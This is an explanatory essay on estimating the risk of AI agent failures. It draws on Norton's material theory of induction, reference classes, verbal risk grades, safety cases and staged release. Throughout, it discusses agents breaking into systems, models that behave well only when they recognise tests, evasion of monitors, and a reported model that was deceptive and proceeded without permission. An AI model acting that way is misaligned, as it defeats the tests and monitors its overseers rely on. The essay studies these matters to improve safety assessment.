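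The philosophers John Worrall and Thomas Kelly asked Norton how the chain begins, since the first person to generalise from experience would have had no general facts to rely on. Norton doubts that there was a first generalisation, because early humans would hardly have separated inference from hunches, hearsay and memory. Kelly had joked that the problem resembled the chicken and the egg, and Norton accepted the comparison. If we trace the generations back, the ancestors gradually stop being recognisable as chickens and eggs, so there is no first one to explain.

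Skeels argues in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that this still doesn't solve Hume's problem, partly because Norton's theory has two versions. In the first, a fact supports an inference even if nobody knows it, while the second requires the person making the inference to know the fact. Kelly had objected that the first version would make the problem trivial, because induction would be justified as long as we lived in a world where it happens to work. The second version brings back the question of how people came to know the fact. Norton later replied that a belief can draw support from other beliefs that are no closer to observation, so knowledge needn't rest on a single foundation.

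The company doesn't have to solve Hume's problem to approve or reject an agent, since every method shares that problem. But the difference between the two versions matters in practice. If nobody has checked whether the agent's failures are independent and have a constant rate, the bound may still be correct, but the company has no good reason to rely on it.

Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, agrees that no formal rule works everywhere but thinks that facts are only part of what supports an inference. Scientists also rely on theories that may be false and on deliberate simplifications. The objection applies to the rule of three, which assumes that tasks are independent, although no two are perfectly so. The company only needs to know that they are independent enough for the error to be tolerable.

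### If nobody knows the relevant facts

The philosopher Richard Dawid asked what Norton would have us infer when no supporting fact is available. Dawid's example, which Peden (2021) examines in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, uses an imaginary dome invented by Norton. The dome is perfectly smooth and specially shaped, and a particle rests on top of it. Newton's laws allow the particle to stay there forever or to start sliding at any time in any direction, even though nothing pushes it. The laws give no probabilities for these outcomes.

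Suppose that experimenters repeat this 20,000 times and the particle always starts to slide after 16.8 seconds. Most people would expect the same next time, but nothing in the theory supports that expectation. According to Peden, Norton replied that the experimenters may come to doubt that their theory is complete, and that a better theory would then support the prediction. But if they remain certain that it is complete, he said, they have no reason to expect 16.8 seconds again. Norton compared them to a gambler who is sure that roulette spins are independent and therefore shouldn't expect black even after 20,000 blacks in a row.

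Peden finds the comparison weak, because the gambler knows the probabilities and the experimenters don't. He instead defends Norton with a fact that the experimenters can use without knowing the probabilities. In any large finite population, more than 99% of the possible samples of 20,000 match the population's make-up to within one percentage point. Without a reason to think otherwise, the experimenters can therefore assume that their sample is representative.

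The same reasoning supports the rule of three. If the agent would fail on more than 3 in 10,000 of all its future tasks, fewer than 5% of the possible samples of 10,000 tasks would contain no failure. But Peden accepts that the inference fails when there is evidence of biased sampling. The dome's experimenters have no such evidence, but the company does. It knows that its testers chose the tasks, that new kinds of task will appear and that some models recognise tests, so it can't assume that its sample is representative just because most possible samples are.

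### One method for everything

A Bayesian can accept what Norton says about bismuth and wax and still use Bayes' theorem for both. *Why Not Bayes*, which criticises this position, describes its central idea as treating belief and inductive inference solely with the probability calculus. The uniformity of elements goes into the prior and the likelihood, so a Bayesian who knows that samples of an element rarely differ assigns a high probability to all of them melting at the same temperature.

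Norton replies that the result then depends mostly on the facts. He asks whether seeing one white swan supports the claim that all swans are white. We can't answer this with Bayes' theorem until we specify how likely a white swan would be if the claim were false. Seeing one doubles the odds in favour of the claim if half of all swans would otherwise be white, but hardly changes them if all but one in 10,000 would be.

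When facts supply all the numbers, nobody disputes the result. Reiss gives the example of a medical test that detects 95% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 99% of healthy people. If 15% of the patients have the disease, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a positive result has it is

(0.95 × 0.15)/(0.95 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85) ≈ 94%

He contrasts this with a newly discovered bird species, of which someone has seen one black specimen. The prior probability that all the birds are black might be one half, because either they all are or they are not. It might instead be one in six, if there are six main colours, or less, if colours vary continuously. The company would have the same difficulty if it gave equal probabilities to everything its agent might do. Failure would be 50% likely if the company listed the outcomes as "failure" and "no failure", but 75% likely if it listed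 them as "unauthorised login", "unauthorised payment", "deleted files" and "no failure".

Bayesians often answer that, with enough data, people who start with different priors will reach similar estimates. Reiss objects that this takes a long run of evidence and requires assumptions about independence that rarely hold. For rare failures, there is seldom nearly enough data.

A frequentist can also claim that one method fits every problem. Norton describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, in which a claim gains support by passing a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Testers put their knowledge of the failure process into a statistical model, which they check separately. Running the agent on 10,000 random tasks severely tests the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, but barely tests the claim that it fails less than once in a million. Like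 Bayes' theorem, this standard depends on facts, such as how the testers chose the tasks and whether the agent could recognise them.

### Can every problem have a probability?

Norton also argues that probabilities do not apply to some problems. In *There are no universal rules for induction* (2010), he considers physical systems whose laws allow several outcomes but give none of them a probability, and maintains that Bayesians "cannot responsibly analyze" them. His dome is one such system.

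A Bayesian who tried would have to spread probability over the moments at which the particle might start to slide. The Bayesian can't give every second the same probability, because there are infinitely many seconds and the total would be zero or infinite. Some periods must therefore be treated as more likely than others of the same length, although nothing in the physics supports this. The low probabilities would also mislead because, as Norton points out in *Probability Disassembled*, a low probability in this calculus represents disbelief, not ignorance.

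Many Bayesians would reply that a probability is a person's degree of confidence and doesn't need to match anything in the physics. They usually argue that someone whose degrees of confidence break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Norton answers that avoiding such bets is useful but doesn't make a person's conclusions likely to be true. An assessor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% can both avoid such bets.

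This reply works against anyone who offers such a number as evidence. It works less well against someone who needs a number to make a decision, since approving the agent's release implies some limit on the risk even if nobody writes it down. AI also differs from the dome, where a complete theory leaves the probability open. For AI catastrophes, people have only many incomplete facts, such as records of agents breaking into servers and of monitors that missed them. These facts can make some probabilities hard to defend, even if they may not determine a single one.

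### Choosing a reference class

To estimate a probability from a frequency, an assessor has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which the frequency comes. Most events belong to many such sets. Suppose the agent's next task involves a password, and that 100 of its 10,000 test tasks did too. The company might consider any of these records:

| Reference class | Failures | Failure rate |
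|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's tests | 0 of 10,000 | at most 3 in 10,000 |
| Its tests with passwords | 0 of 100 | at most 3 in 100 |
| Anthropic's test runs that could have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 4 in 100,000 |
| AISI's runs of a hacking challenge | 10 of 122 | 8 in 100 |

The two observed failure rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, and the two upper bounds by a factor of 100.

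Peden gives part of the usual answer, which is that we should use a narrower group that includes the case if its frequency is different. But no group is clearly the narrowest one worth using. If we describe the next task in enough detail, it has never happened before, so we have no record of similar tasks to use.

Every way of stopping earlier relies on a view of the failure process. Someone who uses all 10,000 tests assumes that passwords make no difference. Using Anthropic's runs makes sense only if its models and the company's agent fail for similar reasons. Leaving out AISI's runs because their task was to break into systems is reasonable, but it is also a judgement about what causes break-ins. A Bayesian can give several classes different weights, but has to decide how similar their failure rates are likely to be.

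The doomsday argument shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of reference class. In one version, the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's history. There is then a 97.5% chance that at least 2.5% of that history is still to come, which would make the future at least 1/39 as long as the past. If humanity is 200,000 years old, it has a 97.5% chance of surviving at least another 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues cite this result and another version of the argument that gives a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century.

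If the class instead includes the roughly two million years of the human genus, the same calculation gives 51,000 years. If it covers only the 70 years in which people have lived alongside AI programs, the result is less than two years. The calculation gives no basis for choosing among these classes. An assessor would need a reason to think that the danger depends on the age of the species, the genus or the technology, and an assessor who had one would hardly need the argument.

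### From process to method

The table shows which method suits different kinds of knowledge about a failure, and whether someone who uses Bayes' theorem for everything would disagree.

| What assessors know about the failure | Method it supports | Would a universal Bayesian disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Its triggers are stable and independent | Count failures in random tests and compute a bound | Hardly, unless the prior is strong |
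| It comes from a hidden design fault | Examine the design, try varied inputs, and ask how often similar designs proved sound | Only in description |
| It lies at the end of a continuous score with a smooth tail | Extrapolate the tail and check forecasts on held-out data | Only in description, if the shape of the tail is known |
| It needs known parts to fail in known ways | Combine measured failure rates in a fault tree or event tree | Only in description |
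| The system reacts to tests | Use tests that it can't tell from real use, inspect its internal activity, and monitor it after release | Only in description, if the Bayesian has thought of the reaction |
| It would be a single unprecedented event | Model the steps, watch for warning signs, and report a range of judgements | In substance |

When triggers are stable and independent, Bayesian and frequentist estimates differ much only if the Bayesian starts with a strong prior. That prior needs its own evidence, such as the records of similar systems.

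Frequentists and Bayesians can give the same advice in different words. Suppose the company's filter has a hidden design fault that lets certain addresses through. If the testers try one blocked address 1,000 times, the last 999 results add nothing, because a conventional program will do the same thing each time. A frequentist would say that the tests aren't independent. A Bayesian would say that the later results are equally probable whether or not the fault exists, so they don't change the odds that it does. Both would tell the testers to try different addresses.

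The difficulty with a smooth tail is knowing what "smooth" means. Norton points out that people who fit the simplest curve to data must first choose suitable variables and a suitable family of curves, and that they use facts about the subject to guide both choices. They would try an exponential curve for growth and a wave for a repeating process.

The earlier forecast for the agent extended a line through two measured points to estimate a failure probability of one in 60 for the riskiest one in a million tasks. If the company had instead plotted the logarithm of the failure probability against the logarithm of the share of tasks, a straight line through the same two points would have given a forecast of certain failure on those tasks. The expected number of failures in ten million tasks would have risen from 1.3 to about 20. More measurements could show which line fits better over the measured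 range, but only knowledge of how the failures arise could justify extending that line much further. A Bayesian unsure which scale to use would include both lines and report a wider range.

When a system's parts and the links between them are known, the choice of method is largely a choice of notation. Beard and colleagues cite a proof that every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network. If the links are certain enough, the conclusion can even follow by deduction. Norton's example is Newton's law of gravity. Newton proved that if the sun's pull weakened with distance at any rate other than the inverse square, the axis of a planet's nearly circular orbit would slowly turn. Astronomers saw no such turning, and this observation, together with the proof, implied the inverse-square law. The company could reason similarly if it knew that the agent could reach the network only through the filter,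 and had proved that the filter blocked every unlisted address. It could then conclude, without counting clean tasks, that the agent couldn't log in at an unlisted address. That conclusion could be wrong only if one of the two premises was wrong.

If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, Bayesians, frequentists and Norton would all agree that a clean test record doesn't show that the agent is safe. A Bayesian would say that the record leaves the odds between a safe agent and one that merely recognises tests unchanged, because both would pass. A frequentist would say that the tests weren't severe, and Norton would say that the fact needed to support the inference is missing.

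The agreement ends if nobody has thought of the reaction to tests. The Bayesian's calculation then leaves out the possibility that matters most, so a long clean record looks reassuring. The assessor can reserve some probability for unknown explanations, but can't calculate how likely the record would be under an explanation nobody has described. Frequentists have a similar problem, because they can check their model only for faults they know how to look for.

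The two views differ substantially over a single unprecedented event, such as a general loss of control over AI. A universal Bayesian would give a probability, or at least a range, and revise it as evidence arrives. On Norton's theory, a probability is supported only to the extent that facts about AI support it. Present facts could support claims about some of the steps leading to such an event, such as how often a model evades a monitor in a test, but not a single figure for the whole path. Supporters of either view might recommend the same research, since both would want to know more about those steps. They would disagree on whether a government should treat 3% as better supported than 0.3%. Norton's position is stronger here, because no known facts about the process favour either figure by anything like a factor of ten.

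## How are these estimates used in deciding whether to release an AI system?

Whoever approves the company's agent has to compare the estimated risk with some limit. For critical aircraft systems, the limit is a probability. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds and verbal grades instead. They also increasingly write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

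### Capability thresholds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, according to Touzet and colleagues. The likelihoods and amounts of harm in such a model can be numbers or categories, such as those in Britain's National Risk Register. In 2025, Touzet and colleagues criticised the public estimates of developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for measuring little beyond capabilities.

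OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to the "systemic" risks in the EU's AI Act and the "catastrophic" risks in California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the same standard applies during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

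This kind of threshold determines when a developer must take precautions, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Two people could therefore agree on a model's test scores and still disagree about whether its risks are sufficiently minimised.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. It would base the limits on other tests as well as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

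### Verbal grades

Anthropic grades risks in words. Under its current policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thezvi regards the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its grade for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated AI research at "low", but the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic as less sure of this grade than before, because models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

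An earlier rating shows how wide a range of probabilities such words can cover. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models, acting on their own, would take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. One reader could take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million and AI experts put it at 1 in 5,000, yet either group could have described its estimate in those words.

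Suppose the catastrophe would kill ten million people:

| Meaning given to the grade | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 10 |

A society that accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths would forbid the release under the first two readings and allow it under the last two.

Verbal grades are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, each based on a different kind of evidence. It grades such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

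For illustration, take "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%, and suppose that each is the conclusion someone would draw from that evidence alone after starting at even odds. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² ≈ 0.018

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%. If they all reflect the same underlying facts, the combined probability stays at about 20%. The first result deserves the words "very unlikely" much more than the second. Some overlap is plausible, because a model that recognises tests could mislead several kinds of assessment at once, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

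How much of this reasoning outside reviewers can check depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether the report's conclusions follow from the evidence they were given, but can't easily find evidence that the report left out.

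### Safety cases for training

In 2024 Anthropic thought that a safety case should ideally give "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 focus on what a developer should do. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

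The measures recommended in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if that rate passes a set limit. They should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and have their own models attack the isolated training environments to find gaps. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

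These measures should lower the risk, but a company could adopt all of them without knowing what risk remains. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a separate decision is still needed before anyone uses the model.

### How confidence in a safety case depends on its parts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in such an argument. Their example is an argument that a system lacks the ability to do serious harm through hacking. The main claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on two others: the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these depends on further claims and evidence.

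If the conclusion needs every claim, and the claims are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each. For ten claims held at 95%, the result is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so ten claims that each seem fairly secure give only 60% confidence in the whole. A second method adds up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% make 50%, which leaves at least 50% confidence whether or not the claims are independent. If all the doubts have the same cause, the confidence could be as high as 95%.

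Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a fragment of the hacking argument with seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. With 50 components, they would need 99.9%. They expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially when a claim depends on a judgement about the future. They had language models play the experts in a Delphi procedure to make these judgements easier to reproduce, although this does not ensure that the judgements are correct.

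As with the collider, a second independent argument helps. If each of the ten claims has two independent arguments, each 95% likely to be sound, confidence in all ten claims together rises from 60% to about 97.5%.

The way claims combine in a safety argument can matter more than the confidence in each one. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests don't bring out subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If each claim were independently 90% likely to be true, confidence in safety would be 66% if safety required all four and 99.99% if any one were enough. The right figure is probably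 somewhere in between. Detectable reasoning would help even if training had encouraged subversion, but only if somebody acted on the warning.

Confidence of 60% in a safety case leaves a 40% chance that its argument is flawed, which is different from a 40% chance of disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare the confidence figure to the reliability of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 95% of the time. Ord and colleagues' formula multiplies the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of disaster if it is. If a flawed argument would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the 40% doubt adds 1 in 2,500 to the risk.

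A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim, but that confidence is useful only when the claim, if true, would justify the release. The company's clean tests already support a bound of 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but that bound allows 3,000 unauthorised logins.

### When a decision doesn't need an exact probability

With $10 million to gain and $1 billion to lose, the company should accept at most a 1% chance of a break-in. It often needs to know only whether the risk is above or below that limit.

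Suppose the agent had failed once in its 10,000 tests. The 95% lower bound on the failure rate would be about 5 in a million, and the upper bound would be about 4.7 in 10,000, more than 90 times higher. Even the lower bound means about 51 failures in ten million tasks, so the company could reject the agent without knowing where in this range the rate lies. Similarly, it could approve an agent if even the highest defensible estimate was below the limit.

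When the *upper* bound is above the limit, as it is after the company's 10,000 clean tests, the case for release is unproven, but the agent hasn't been shown to be dangerous. The company can collect more evidence, add safeguards or withhold the agent.

A developer can also decide against releasing a model by comparing it with an existing one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and tended to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to prefer the older model, but the comparison doesn't show that the older model is safe enough.

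### How much evidence should the company demand?

The company could lose a hundred times as much by releasing a dangerous agent as by holding back a safe one. The greater the loss from a wrong release, the more evidence the company should require. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about safety cases, and note that AI developers, unlike makers of cars and aircraft, have no standard for how much assurance is enough.

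Suppose an assessor initially thinks an agent is equally likely to never break in or to break in at a known rate. The table shows how many tests without a break-in would lower the estimated chance of one to the acceptable level.

| Loss from a break-in | Highest acceptable chance | Tests if a bad agent fails once in 10,000 tasks | Tests if it fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 33% | 7,000 | 700,000 |
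| $1 billion | 1% | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | 115,000 | 11.5 million |

When the loss rises from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the number of tests needed rises only 2.5-fold, because each clean test multiplies the odds in the agent's favour. The number of tests needed rises a hundredfold if the bad agent fails a hundred times less often.

For the largest losses, however, the quality of the tests matters more than their number. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent is dangerous and behaves well only because it recognises tests, running more tests that it recognises cannot reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000.

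OpenAI weighed unequal consequences in this way in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra because it had determined that the model "may have" a critical level of hacking ability. If that was a false alarm, the precautions caused unnecessary delay and extra computing, but waiting for proof might have led to another break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many tasks stayed paused until OpenAI had upgraded their environments, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used for the work it covered.

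### Releasing a system in stages

Some evidence comes only from real use, so a developer can give the system a small amount of real work, then more if nothing goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a version for driverless cars that Bishop and others call "confidence bootstrapping". Conservative Bayesian inference gives a worst-case chance that the cars will complete the next limited period without a failure. Exposure is kept low at first. As the cars continue to operate safely, the worst-case prediction improves, which allows a larger next stage.

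Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the company's agent has no relevant fault, and the company wants at least a 95% chance, even in the worst case, that each stage will pass without a failure. Each stage can then be a fifth as large as the total number of tests and tasks completed so far without a failure. After 10,000 failure-free tests, the first stage is 2,000 real tasks and the second is 2,400. The company would need 38 stages to complete ten million tasks. If the assessor could justify 90% confidence, each stage could be three times as large as the total so far, and five stages would be enough.

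Releasing the agent in stages lets the company stop early if the agent fails. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 tasks. If the company releases it for all ten million tasks at once and learns of the failures only afterwards, it should expect about 1,000 of them. If it checks the results after each of the 38 stages and stops once it finds a failure, it should expect about 1.2. Staging doesn't make the agent itself safer, so with 50% confidence that it has no fault, the worst-case chance that all ten million tasks go well is still about 50%.

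Faster monitoring has a similar effect. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern in its research systems, according to Help Net Security. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. But in that hour, 10,000 copies of an agent that takes ten minutes per task would complete 60,000 tasks. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, that would mean about six more failures.

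OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a staged process for releasing its own models. Models start in isolated research environments, then employees use them for practical work, and then they become available outside the company, with a safety review before each step. During internal use, OpenAI had found one model taking misaligned actions. It developed a new monitor that could pause the model's work, and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on problems like those already seen, but the replay covered only a small set of known failures.

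Staged release depends on being able to recover from early failures. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left the company over its habit of fixing problems as they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his argument that AI laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineering or aviation, even though an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than a single reactor meltdown. The company could survive one unauthorised login and correct its agent, even though it has decided to allow none. After an irreversible loss of control, nobody could correct the system and begin the next stage.

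Early failures also have to resemble later ones. If an agent completes a million tasks without failure while it can't reach the network, the company learns almost nothing about whether it will misuse a password once it can. OpenAI, for example, relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment as the model gains wider access. It also tests alignment during the research stage, but a model may cause no harm there because the isolation held, and that protection is weaker once customers use the model.
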